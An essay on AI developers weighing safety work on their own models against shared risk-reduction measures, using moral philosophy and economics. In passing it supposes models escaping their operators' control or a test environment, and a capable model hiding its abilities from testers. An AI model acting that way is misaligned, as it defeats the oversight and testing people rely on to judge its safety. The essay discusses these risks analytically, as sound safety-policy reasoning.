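# Whether AI developers may put their own systems' safety before shared risk reduction

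## What the question asks

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable at present, employ staff to keep those models from causing harm. Suppose one such company has 100 of these staff and plans to release a new model in six months. It can assign all 100 to test that model, build its safeguards and protect it from theft. Or it can keep 70 on those tasks and give the other 30 work that would also make rivals' models safer, such as writing tests that any company could run or drafting a common standard. The new model would then get less testing before release than it might have had. Whether the company may keep all 100 on its own model, and on what grounds, is both an ethical and an economic question.

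In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) suggested that when a careless company leads the field, the more responsible companies behind it should perhaps put research that the leader could adopt ahead of reducing the risks from their own deployments. He gave nearly the opposite advice to safety staff at a careless company with several competitors at its level, who should focus on keeping that company from causing a catastrophe and leave research for everybody's benefit to people elsewhere. He gave each case only a sentence or two, but together they show that the answer can depend heavily on who else is building AI.

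Developers face this choice mainly because their systems could harm people other than their own customers. A shared catastrophe is a disaster that any one of several developers could cause and that would harm people everywhere. A model might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, or escape the control of the people running it. Several companies could cause the same disaster because they build similar systems by similar methods, and so could groups that can't afford frontier training. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy. Groups with far less money can then copy the system and build on it.

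A company that makes only its own models safe leaves the risk from other developers in place. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing such a disaster (the figures are invented). The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one of the five makes its own models perfectly safe, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of OpenAI's policy on severe risks, also argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, others might still deploy dangerous ones.

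### Own-system safety and common measures

Own-system safety consists of the measures a developer takes to lower the risk from its own models. These include testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, training it to refuse help with weapons, confining an experimental system to computers where it can do little damage, and protecting the weights from thieves. They also include delaying or abandoning a model that fails its tests. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts the willingness to do both as part of developing AI responsibly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, acknowledged that responsible development requires research and testing, can make products perform less well or prevent their release, and may lose a company the advantage of reaching the market first.

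Common measures lower the risk from many developers' models at once. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a study of how United States competition law bears on such work, lists several that companies could arrange among themselves:

- joint testing of one another's models;
- reports to one another of incidents and near misses;
- exchange of safety methods;
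- open technical standards for testing and governance;
- an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold.

Support for binding law also counts as shared risk reduction, since the law would apply to rivals. Anthropic's safety policy similarly separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The category of some measures depends on how many companies join. A developer that pauses training unilaterally, as OpenAI did in 2026, lowers the risk from its own models, but the pause becomes a shared measure if rivals also stop under an agreement.

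Much safety work serves both a developer's own systems and shared risk reduction. When a company publishes a method for catching deceptive behaviour in a model, it protects its own next model and those of any rival that adopts the method. Securing a model's weights against theft also reduces shared risk, though less obviously, because a thief may run the model without its developer's safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, so each gave and received an outside check. Felstead has reservations about the exercise because it covered only models already available to the public.

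*Position* (2025) offers another example. It proposes that the law require frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their large models, on which outsiders could study safety methods. The paper estimates that deriving an analog from a finished frontier model would cost about $12,000, and training one from scratch about $70,000. Both outside researchers and the developers would benefit from the findings. At those prices, developers would probably sacrifice less in money than in whatever the small model revealed about the large one.

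Because of this overlap, a company can easily overstate how much it contributes to shared risk reduction. It could publish a two-page summary of its product testing and call the whole effort a contribution to the field. Assessing the contribution of the 30 people in the opening example means asking how much their work would lower the risk from other companies' models, and how much of that reduction would have happened without them.

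### What the two compete for

The most obvious conflict is over staff and money. An engineer who knows how to measure a model's skill at hacking can spend a few months either testing her employer's model or making her test usable by rivals, which means writing documentation, removing references to internal tools and answering outsiders' questions. Developers face the same conflict over computing power. Felstead suggests that they pool some of it so that smaller companies can afford proper safety testing, but a contributor cannot use those machines for its own tests at the same time.

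Information is harder to divide, because a company that has shared it cannot take it back. Suppose an experimental model escapes its test environment through a flaw in software that every developer uses. If the company tells its rivals that evening, they can fix the flaw too. But the company would also spread word of the flaw before its own engineers have fixed it everywhere, and show competitors some of what the model can do. Its lawyers may also object, because sharing commercially sensitive information with competitors can attract antitrust scrutiny.

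Common safety measures can also take time from a developer's work on its own system. A developer may have six weeks between the end of training and the planned release. If it gives two of them to testers from other companies, and the two sets of tests cannot run at the same time, it has four left for its own. Some common measures would instead give developers more time for safety work. Felstead describes a scheme from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for coordinated pausing, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models, and all resume only after they have met certain safety thresholds. A company whose own model had passed would have to stop because another company's model failed, but its safety staff would gain weeks to work on its own system that competition might otherwise have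 denied them. The obstacle is partly legal, because a court might see the pause as an agreement to restrict output, which American courts ordinarily condemn without weighing its benefits.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

An executive who announces that the company's own models come first could mean several things, and they need different defences.

The priority claim is that a developer should meet its safety duties for its own systems first if it cannot also do its part in shared risk reduction. The claim does not specify how much the developer should contribute to shared work once it has staff to spare.

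The weighting claim is that a developer should count a given amount of risk from its own system for more than the same amount from a rival's. Suppose a developer must choose between two projects of equal cost, one that cuts the chance of a catastrophe from its own model by 1 in 1,000 and one that cuts the chance from a rival's model by 2 in 1,000. If it counts all risk alike, it chooses the second. If it multiplies risk from its own model by some weight *w*, it chooses the first only when *w* is greater than 2. With a weight of 1.5, it gives extra weight to risk from its own model but still chooses the second project. Anyone who defends the weighting claim therefore needs to say how large the weight is.

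A company can accept the priority claim without any such weight, because an hour of its staff's work may remove more risk when spent on its own model. The staff know that model and can inspect it and change it quickly, while they have no comparable access to anyone else's.

According to the sufficiency claim, a developer that has secured its own systems owes nothing more to common measures. This is a much stronger claim than the priority claim, and one can accept the priority claim and reject this one. The company in the earlier example has 100 safety staff, 30 of them on shared work. In March it discovers that its next model gives real help to people trying to build a biological weapon. It calls the 30 back, and all 100 work on the fault until it is repaired in June. The company then returns the 30 to the shared tests and the common standard, because it thinks it owes its rivals and the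 public that much. It has put its own system first throughout. If it had believed the sufficiency claim, it could have kept the 30 or moved them to product work without thinking it was neglecting a duty.

The word "secured" is also ambiguous. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes what it calls a dangerous valley. Extra work on a system's alignment, the fit between what the system does and what people want from it, may make the system safe enough for its developer to gain by deploying it, but still too dangerous for the deployment to benefit society, because part of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A developer in this position could sincerely report that it had secured its own systems when, by everyone else's standard, it had not.

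### Moral and economic terms

Philosophers separate reasons that refer to the person who has them from reasons that do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, which traces the idea to Thomas Nagel and the present terms to Derek Parfit, illustrates it with a phone call. If I have reason to ring a friend because the call would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral: a call to a stranger that gave as much happiness would do equally well. If it matters that the person is my friend, the reason is agent-relative. Nagel put the difference in terms of the general principle behind a reason, and his form carries over to developers:

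- Agent-neutral: for any developer *p* and any act *A*, if *A* would help prevent an AI catastrophe, *p* has a reason to do *A*.
- Agent-relative: for any developer *p* and any act *A*, if *A* would help prevent a catastrophe from *p*'s own models, *p* has a reason to do *A*.

Both principles apply to every developer, but they lead to different choices when a company could prevent more harm by attending to a rival's model than to its own. The encyclopedia uses theft as an example. If my reason is to limit my own stealing, preventing five thefts by other people gives me no ground to commit one myself. The weighting claim, as a basic moral principle, needs an agent-relative reason like this. The argument from better access to one's own model does not, since it supports working on that model only because doing so happens to remove more risk. Shlegeris's advice is also agent-neutral.

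Negative duties are duties not to cause harm, and positive duties are duties to prevent harm or give help. Lichtenberg (2010) observed in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that nobody disputes that people have negative duties, but that the existence of positive duties to give aid is controversial. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn, who accepted both, held that it generally takes more to justify interfering with people than withholding help from them.

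As a first approximation, own-system safety falls under negative duties and common measures fall under positive ones. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* is hard to fit into this division. Someone poisons a teapot in the morning, knowing that another person will drink from it that afternoon, and still has time to warn the victim. A warning looks like aid, but its purpose is to stop the poisoner's own earlier act from killing. A developer that repairs a dangerous fault in a model it has already released is in a somewhat similar position, though usually without the malice. Misuse by customers is even harder to classify. The philosopher Fiona Woollard, whose work the entry discusses, argues that for people who design machines, the line between doing and allowing harm depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet exist.

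A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer, and economists call the harm to the pedestrians a negative externality. Askell and her co-authors expected AI companies to spend too little on preventing such harms, because the companies would bear only part of the harm themselves.

In a collective action problem, each party does better by not contributing, though all would do better if everyone contributed. Suppose five developers can each contribute $3 million to a shared testing programme, and each contribution brings $1 million of benefit to every developer, including the contributor. If all contribute, each receives $5 million of benefit for its $3 million. But whatever the others do, a company that keeps its money saves $3 million and forgoes only $1 million of benefit. A company that keeps its money and still uses the programme the others paid for is free riding.

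Askell and colleagues found the same structure in the race to build AI. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut too, and all finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems. The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they granted may be weak or absent. They say a company "cooperates" when it keeps up its spending on the safety of its own systems. On that view, some of a company's work on its own systems' safety already contributes to the common good, even though it sets the company back in the race and the company has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

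## Moral reasons for a developer to secure its own systems first

Askell and her co-authors observed that a developer benefits everyone when it maintains its spending on the safety of its own models. Most people would say that it also has a more specific duty to the public, to keep its own models from hurting them. There are four arguments for putting that duty before shared risk reduction. They support different claims, and the last supports little safety work beyond what is profitable.

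### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The first argument builds on the difference between negative and positive duties:

1. Causing harm takes more justification than failing to prevent it.
2. A developer that releases an unsafe model causes the harm that follows, whereas one that neglects common measures only fails to prevent harm from other companies' models.
3. A developer therefore needs a stronger justification for neglecting the safety of its own models than for neglecting common measures.

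This is a version of the weighting claim. It also implies the priority claim if the extra weight is large enough to settle most conflicts over staff and time.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) defended the first premise by appeal to rights. Suppose a man lies trapped on a road, and others may run him over whenever they would gain more from it than he would lose. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Quinn says that such a man has no real say over his own body, which seems to belong to the community. For the body to be his, his refusal must sometimes outweigh the greater needs of others. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not shown what is special about rights against harm, since one could just as well divide rights into those of children and those of adults and rank one set higher. Fiona Woollard tried to fill this gap by arguing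 that people own their bodies and belongings only if others may neither damage them nor freely demand their use. The ban on doing harm therefore comes with a permission to allow some harm. A developer that treats shared risk-reduction measures as optional relies on this permission, though it is doubtful that a corporation needs it as much as a person does.

James Rachels attacked the first premise with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn answered that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad. The police can justify entering a home without permission more easily than a neighbour can, yet an unjustified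 break-in by the police is, if anything, worse.

On Quinn's answer, a company can appeal to the distinction if it stays out of shared measures to reduce risk because it has found a serious fault in its own model. If it has no good reason to stay out, it may be as much to blame as a company that releases a dangerous model.

The second premise fits best when the model itself does the damage. Quinn thought that a person can kill without acting, through an object that acts for him. For example, a passenger kills someone tied to the track if he could stop his train but lets it crush them because he wants to reach his destination. A developer is in much the same position if it learns that a running model is dangerous and leaves it on for the revenue.

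The extra weight a developer gives its own risks should probably be smaller for misuse by customers than for a model that escapes control. Philippa Foot called the removal of a barrier to harm "enabling" and counted it as a way of allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland instead place enabling between doing and merely allowing harm. They argue that people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. A developer whose model helps a terrorist culture a pathogen probably belongs in this middle category.

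A developer can contribute to the harm from rivals' models, so the other half of the premise, that it merely fails to prevent this harm, is also too simple. Lichtenberg argues that the traditional picture of harm, in which one person's separate act observably affects particular victims, no longer covers the ways ordinary conduct hurts people. If one company's early release leads a rival to cut its testing from eight weeks to three, the first company has contributed to the danger from the rival's model.

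These arguments rest on intuitions about cases, and the way a case is described can change those intuitions. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatments for a disease expected to kill 600. When one option was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When the same option was described as one in which 400 would die, 22% did. Some critics suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing harm reflects a similar effect. Frances Kamm replied with the case of a driver who is taking five people to hospital for an antidote and can arrive in time only by running over a healthy man in the road. Running him over still seems wrong, although he and the five all stand to lose their lives, so a difference between losses and missed gains can't explain the verdict. Camilla Colombo argues more cautiously that the distinction is a reliable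 rule of thumb in ordinary cases but less reliable in cases that are unusual or thinly described. An AI catastrophe is both, which is a reason to be more confident that the first argument supports securing one's own systems first than about how much weight it should carry.

### Risk without consent

Releasing an AI system usually exposes people to a risk of harm rather than harming them immediately. If harm follows, its having been uncertain doesn't mean that the developer merely allowed it. Someone who puts small doses of poison in a victim's meals kills him if he dies from them, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving. But this doesn't settle how much risk one may impose on others, or on what terms.

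*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi ride in which you are in the back seat with your two closest relatives, a drawbridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. He identifies three differences: the probability of disaster from AI is unknown, the potential gains and losses are vastly larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk. Häggström thinks all three strengthen Altman's obligation to hold back.

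In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse. If each person on Earth could refuse a large engineering project, nobody could build one, but a weaker procedure would expose people who had never agreed. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This weakens the case for putting one's own system first, because no developer can obtain that kind of consent by working on its own model. If the wrong lies partly in deciding for everybody, supporting democratic control of AI is one of the few ways a company can put it right.

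The duty also cannot be to impose no risk at all. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that nearly everything people do may have unforeseeable harmful effects in the distant future, so a strict rule against causing harm would seem to require people to do as little as possible. Häggström accepts that some probabilities, such as 10⁻³⁰, are too small to matter. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 8,000 expected deaths from a single product. He gives this figure serious weight but hesitates to rest the whole case on it, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

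The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th. Those releases could come from any company, so the acceptable risk for one developer's next model depends on how many models other developers are releasing.

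Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers and thinks that present testing cannot meet it. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use, a capable model might hide its abilities from testers, and testers must run the model before they know whether it is safe to run. If he is right, a developer that waits for proof of safety before lending staff to shared work will never lend any, and the priority claim will in practice become the sufficiency claim. To prevent this, the company needs a stopping rule, for instance that the 30 people in the opening example return to shared work once its model has passed a stated set of tests and outsiders have checked the results.

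A developer that cannot both test its model and contribute to common measures can usually just postpone the release, as a driver who has no time to check his brakes because he promised to help a neighbour can leave the car at home. The duty not to impose risk then requires the developer to delay the product, but not to recall the 30. The first argument supports recalling them mainly when delay would not remove the danger, because the model is already in use or someone might steal the weights.

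### Answering for one's own acts

A second argument makes no use of victims' rights:

1. Each agent answers for what it does in a way that it does not answer for what others do.
2. What a developer's models do as a result of its decisions is, in the relevant sense, something that the developer does.
3. A developer therefore has a reason to prevent a catastrophe from its own models that it does not have in the case of a rival's.

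This argument restates the weighting claim as a basic moral principle, and the reason in its conclusion is agent-relative in Nagel's sense. Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of the first premise in 1973, in an attack on utilitarianism, the view that one should always bring about the best outcome. He said utilitarians accept "negative responsibility", the view that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about. In his example, George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons, gets a job offer from a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams doubted that this could be right, since it requires George to set aside his deepest convictions because of what someone else would do.

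Several AI companies began with the reasoning that Williams distrusted. On Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. Each group of founders in effect took a job like George's to keep someone worse from doing it. They entered the field because they thought outcomes mattered more than clean records, so they can't easily cite Williams when shared work would prevent more harm than work on their own model.

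It is also unclear whether a company has the kind of integrity he had in mind. George's convictions shape his life. An engineer at a developer may have such convictions too, and they may give her a reason to resign, but a company's board can vote to change its mission.

Samuel Scheffler's defence of the first premise transfers to companies more easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his 2004 paper difficult to interpret. On its reading, people who hold themselves to any moral standard regulate their own conduct, and because regulating one's conduct is something one does, they must already attach special importance to what they do. Companies regulate their conduct through policies, budgets and officers who can stop a release, and outsiders blame the companies when these fail.

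The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks that the poisoner of the teapot must warn her victim even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning. This puts the weight *w* from the opening section above 5. But he thinks that she may not drive over an unconscious man on a mountain road, even if that is the only way to deliver the warning and five people are about to drink from the pot. So the duty to stop one's own earlier act from killing is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue and weaker than the duty not to kill now. By analogy, a developer whose released model has a deadly fault should repair it before turning to a considerably larger danger elsewhere. I would not apply the figure of 5 to AI, however, because it comes from judgements about a murderer, and a company that took reasonable care before release resembles her only in part.

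The second argument does answer one common excuse developers give for building a dangerous system, which is that someone else would build it if they did not. Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible" and replies that an explanation of conduct does not automatically excuse it. Howard-Snyder gives the example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time, but this does not make Franz any less guilty.

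### Dividing the work

Robert Goodin's account of special duties needs no extra weight. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, was writing about states and citizens, and argued that special duties are general duties that a moral community has shared out. Applied to AI, the argument would run:

1. Everyone has a general duty to protect people from catastrophe.
2. A group often discharges such a duty best by putting each member in charge of one part of it.
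3. A developer knows and controls its own models better than anyone else does.
4. Each developer should therefore take charge of its own models first.

Goodin imagines hundreds of people on a beach watching a swimmer drown. If they all rushed in, they would get in one another's way, and several might drown. So the community appoints a lifeguard, and everyone else should normally let the lifeguard work. Likewise, a hospital with *n* patients does better to assign each one to a particular doctor than to have every doctor spend 1/*n* of the day on each, partly because nobody can keep track of a great many cases at once. A developer's safety staff have the same informational advantage with their own model.

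The third argument supports the priority claim without counting a death caused by one company's model for more than a death caused by another's, so it appeals to people who reject the first two arguments. But it also makes the priority depend on results. Goodin says that special duties take all their moral force from general duties, which can override them when the division of responsibility works badly.

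Assigning responsibility for particular people to particular protectors can leave someone out. Goodin gives the example of an acutely ill patient who, through a clerical error, is on no doctor's list. The patient becomes the responsibility of all the doctors, who may not refuse help on the ground that they have patients of their own. Goodin thinks the same holds when the assigned protector is unwilling or unable to do the job.

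The division of labour in AI safety leaves some dangers with nobody responsible for them and others with developers who neglect their own systems. If a company publishes a model's weights and then goes bankrupt, copies remain in use with nobody in charge of them. Nobody is in charge of stolen weights either. Some dangers arise only when models from several companies interact, so each developer can inspect its own model and find nothing wrong. In all these cases, a company cannot justify putting its own models first by pointing to the division of labour, because nobody who has been assigned the danger will deal with it.

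Goodin adds that bathers who want to swim without having to rescue anyone must make sure in advance that the beach has a lifeguard. By the same reasoning, developers that want to concentrate on their own models owe some effort to ensure that every dangerous model has a competent guardian. Goodin also thinks that if the community has given some states too many people to care for and too few resources, it should redistribute resources or help them. Developers may likewise owe resources to a start-up that has a dangerous model but only three safety engineers.

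In the abstract of a later talk, published in Stockholm University's *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, Goodin denies that people have a general duty to help others do their duty, though he argues that they do have a duty to let others do it. This is compatible with a developer having to step in when a rival fails, because the developer owes that to the people in danger, not to the rival. The duty to let others do their duty is less demanding, but a company could still breach it, for example by suppressing a finding that a rival needs to repair its own model.

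### Loyalty to owners

Managers may say that they have no right to spend other people's money on the safety of the whole industry. The economist Milton Friedman gave this thought its classic form in a 1970 essay, which held that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Rauterberg (2016) describes shareholder theory, the position that descends from it, as the pursuit of owners' interests within the limits of the law, and contrasts it with the leading view in business ethics, on which managers should balance the interests of everyone whom the firm affects. As an argument about AI safety it would go:

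1. Managers owe their loyalty to the owners, and may spend the owners' money only to advance the owners' interests within the law.
2. A fault in the company's own model threatens the owners with lawsuits and lost customers, which a fault in a rival's model seldom does.
3. Managers should therefore pay for own-system safety as far as it benefits the owners, and for common measures hardly ever.

The conclusion comes closest to the sufficiency claim, but it sets a very low standard for when a system is secure. The developer stops spending on safety once its owners no longer gain from it, even if outsiders are still in danger. The owners' gain is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a disaster that bankrupts the company costs them only their shares, however many people it kills. So the argument doesn't even establish that a developer should make its own models safe.

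The philosopher Joseph Heath accepts much of the shareholder view, and argues that society lets firms pursue profit because competition under suitable rules leaves everyone much better off. A review of his work in the *Book Reviews* of the Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal explains this through sport, where a footballer may tackle an opponent but not kick a spectator. Competing firms may likewise treat one another in ways that would be shameful within a family. Because this permission depends on the benefit from competition, it does not cover profits made where the market fails, for instance by putting costs on people outside the sale.

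According to a review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, the book in which Heath develops this view, a firm's duties include minimising harm to outsiders, reducing gaps between what it knows and what others know, and not opposing regulation aimed at correcting market imperfections. The first duty requires a frontier developer to do safety work on its own models even when further work is no longer profitable. The third forbids it from opposing a well-designed safety law on the grounds that the law would cost it money. Neither duty obviously requires it to lend staff to a joint testing programme, so Heath's answer defeats the loyalty argument but does not show that shared measures are obligatory.

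*What's the Point of Efficiency?*, a 2024 article in Business Ethics Quarterly, criticizes Heath's approach. It contends that even perfectly competitive markets can produce serious harms that his principles do not rule out, and that in real markets those principles require either too much of firms or too little. A developer that wants a firm reason not to endanger outsiders therefore still needs the first argument. Loyalty to shareholders cannot override that reason, because shareholders have no right to expose strangers to a catastrophe and so cannot give that right to the managers they hire.

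### Why a product is not like a relative

People sometimes defend "our own models first" by comparing developers with parents, who may look after their own children before other people's. Nearly everyone accepts some partiality of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* lists friends, family, colleagues, fellow citizens and people one has made a promise to among those commonly thought to be owed special obligations, and Seglow (2010) traces such duties to the relationship between the parties. Few have agreed with William Godwin, who in 1793 denied that the word "my" could justify rescuing one's mother from a fire ahead of a great public benefactor.

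The comparison fails because a parent's partiality favours one possible victim over another. A developer that secures its own model first is protecting the public, not the model, and common measures would protect the same public in a shared catastrophe. No member of the public has a special tie to the company like a daughter's tie to her mother. A better comparison is a parent who stops her own son from hitting other children before she intervenes between two strangers' sons. She does this for the sake of the children he might hit and because he is in her charge, so Goodin's division of labour applies here too.

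A company's ties to its employees and customers are real but mostly impersonal. Goodin remarks that the strongest arguments for partiality, including Williams's, concern the personal attachments on which people build their identity, and apply only weakly to links such as shared nationality. He also shows that special ties can lower the care people owe to insiders. Under the international law he cites, a state may let factory fumes damage its own citizens' property but may not let them do the same damage across the border. A developer's investors have accepted some of the risk of its business in return for a share of the profit, but people who have never used its product have not, so the developer should be more careful with them.

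### Causing a small harm to prevent a larger one

Scheffler, whose later work supports the second argument, also stated the best-known puzzle about it. In 1982 he examined "agent-centred restrictions", rules that forbid an act even when doing it once would prevent several other people from doing it. The puzzle is why, if the act is so bad, we shouldn't choose the course on which it happens least.

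Suppose that moving 30 of a developer's staff to shared work would raise the chance of a catastrophe from its own model by 1 in 1,000 and lower the chance of one from rivals' models by 10 in 1,000. Keeping them where they are would be justified only if the developer's own risks counted more than 10 times as much as its rivals', or if the restriction against adding to its own risks were absolute. Quinn's restriction is not absolute, because he thinks strong enough considerations can override it.

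Defenders of restrictions can reply with Kamm's driver, who may not run over one man to save five. The reply is strong when the harm falls on someone who gains nothing from it. In a shared catastrophe, though, the developer raises people's risk by 1 in 1,000 while lowering the same people's risk by 10 in 1,000. Each of them is safer on balance and would have good reason to agree. Quinn's worry about a man whose body belongs to the community has much less force here, and I think a restriction strict enough to forbid the transfer would be hard to justify to the people it was supposed to protect.

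That conclusion depends on numbers the company would have to estimate itself. A company could also use the same reasoning to excuse releasing a poorly tested model, by arguing that a careful company must stay in the lead to restrain careless ones. Judith Jarvis Thomson's later view of the trolley problem helps to answer this excuse. She had long thought that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people on to one, but in 2008 she added a third option, in which the bystander turns the trolley on to himself. Few people would do this, and she concluded that a bystander who would not may not turn it on to a stranger either, any more than he may steal someone's wallet to give to charity. William FitzPatrick replied that so extreme a sacrifice cannot be morally required, and that the reasons to limit the damage remain.

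FitzPatrick's answer is of little help to a developer, because its survival is not at stake. The developer can free resources for shared work by postponing a release or moving engineers from product teams, at a cost in revenue. It should not sacrifice other people's safety until it has tried that.

### Clean hands

Ingmar Persson has objected that a special concern about one's own wrongdoing has an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence". He asks why, if violations of rights are what matters, people should give extra weight to their own instead of weighing everybody's by how serious they are. Applied to a developer, the objection would be that it cares more about whether its own system causes a catastrophe than about whether one happens.

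The objection would be fair against a company that cared only about its record and so sold a dangerous model to a less scrupulous firm, or left the riskiest experiments to a contractor. That would improve its record without making the public safer. The first argument does not support such conduct, because on Quinn's account the reason not to release an unsafe model lies in the rights of the people it might kill. Similarly, a driver can brake for a pedestrian without thinking about his own character. Goodin's argument avoids the objection entirely, since it makes a developer responsible for its own model only as long as that protects people best.

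The second argument is more open to objection because it does refer to the agent. Scheffler would reply that anyone who accepts a moral requirement must treat controlling his own conduct as his particular task, and that Persson, in urging people to reduce violations by everyone, is also telling agents what they should do. I find this a persuasive reason to give one's own conduct some extra weight, but it does not show that other people's conduct should have none. Scheffler offers no defense for a developer that could prevent a rival's disaster by sending it a two-page warning but declines because the disaster would not be its own.

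## Moral reasons to contribute to shared protection

Philosophers have long debated a similar choice about climate change. A person can cut her own emissions or put the same effort into getting governments to cut everyone's. Several of the best-known answers put the political effort first, which is roughly the opposite of the priority claim.

### One driver and the climate

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, asked whether it is wrong to drive a wasteful car on a Sunday just for fun, and found no defensible moral principle that forbids it. He argued that the drive harms nobody, because climate change will happen without it and the drive could not cause climate change by itself. He accepted that people sometimes cause a harm that would have happened anyway. If it takes three people to push an occupied car off a cliff and five are already pushing, a sixth who joins still harms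 the person inside. But the sixth pusher intends the harm and does something unusual, and the Sunday driver does neither. Sinnott-Armstrong thought the driver was more like someone who pours a quart of water into a flooding river.

He still thought people had a duty to do something about the problem. *It's Not My Fault* gives the example of an unsafe bridge that the government ought to repair. If the government does nothing, a citizen has no duty to fill in one of the cracks herself, but she does have a duty to press the government to act. On this view, someone who takes the Sunday drive while campaigning for a law against Sunday drives is doing better than someone who only stays at home. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to release models as fast as its rivals while lobbying for a law to slow them all down.

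Marion Hourdequin replied that integrity is a reason for a person to match her private conduct to the policies she supports. She also drew on Confucian thought, in which people's relationships shape what each of them does, and this weakens the sharp contrast between what is rational for one and what is rational for all. Baylor Johnson, who shares much of Sinnott-Armstrong's view, then granted that people should make some cuts, but he thought these should be limited and should serve the more important duty of organising schemes that bind everyone. Hourdequin's point about relationships fits developers fairly well, because there are few of them, they watch one another closely, and legislators may doubt a company that asks for mandatory tests but skips them itself.

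Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, disagrees with Sinnott-Armstrong about the harm one person's emissions do. He uses a very rough calculation from David Frame, in which an average person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide in her life, shortening other people's lives by some months in total. Broome calls the duty not to do this a duty of justice, because she owes it to particular people who have a right to it. In his view, she must bring her net emissions to zero, if necessary by offsetting, which means having as much gas removed as she adds.

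Broome distinguishes justice from goodness, the duty to make the world better, which isn't owed to anyone in particular. Goodness hardly requires a person to cut her emissions, because offsetting a year's emissions costs a few hundred dollars and extends lives by a day or two, while the same money could cure someone of tuberculosis and extend her life by years or decades. A large government, however, could pay for tuberculosis treatment, malaria control and clean water, and still do further good by reducing emissions. A frontier developer's resources are closer to a government's than to an individual's, so it can't easily claim that it has spent all it could on more urgent causes. Whether a company has a duty of goodness at all is more controversial, since even Heath's demanding account of business ethics did not clearly require contributions to joint testing.

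Elizabeth Cripps gives collective action the strongest priority. In earlier work she separated three kinds of duty: to do what a fair global scheme would require of us if it existed, to help victims or reduce the harm directly, and to promote a scheme that does not yet exist. *Individual Climate Justice Duties* (Cripps 2020) defends promotion as the primary duty. She argues that people who only do their share of an imaginary scheme ignore the many others who won't do theirs. Motivated people would achieve more by persuading the rest or by doing extra themselves. Cripps therefore asks people to work with willing others towards fair, efficient and effective progress, as far as they can without unreasonable sacrifice.

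Cripps says that a person choosing among the many groups she could join should consider where her skills and influence would add most, and then correct for the mistakes that other willing people are likely to make. Suppose 50 people are stranded on an island before a storm, and 20 people on the mainland want to rescue them. One large boat is the best hope, but in some weather only small boats could get through. A woman who is best at repairing the large boat sees that nearly everyone else is working on it, so she gets a small one ready. Similarly, if a developer is good at writing hacking tests but three rivals are already writing them, it should look for work that nobody has taken on.

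*Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* challenges Cripps's ranking, using her own account of collective responsibility to argue that individuals have a duty to reduce their own emissions.

### Where the parallel fails

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument for the Sunday drive depends on no driver being able to cause climate change alone. It does not apply to a developer that skips the tests on its own model, because one developer could cause a shared catastrophe alone. If that model helps someone release a pathogen, people die even if every other company was careful. Campaigning might make up for a drive, but lobbying for a testing law does not make up for skipping the tests, because the untested model is dangerous until the law passes.

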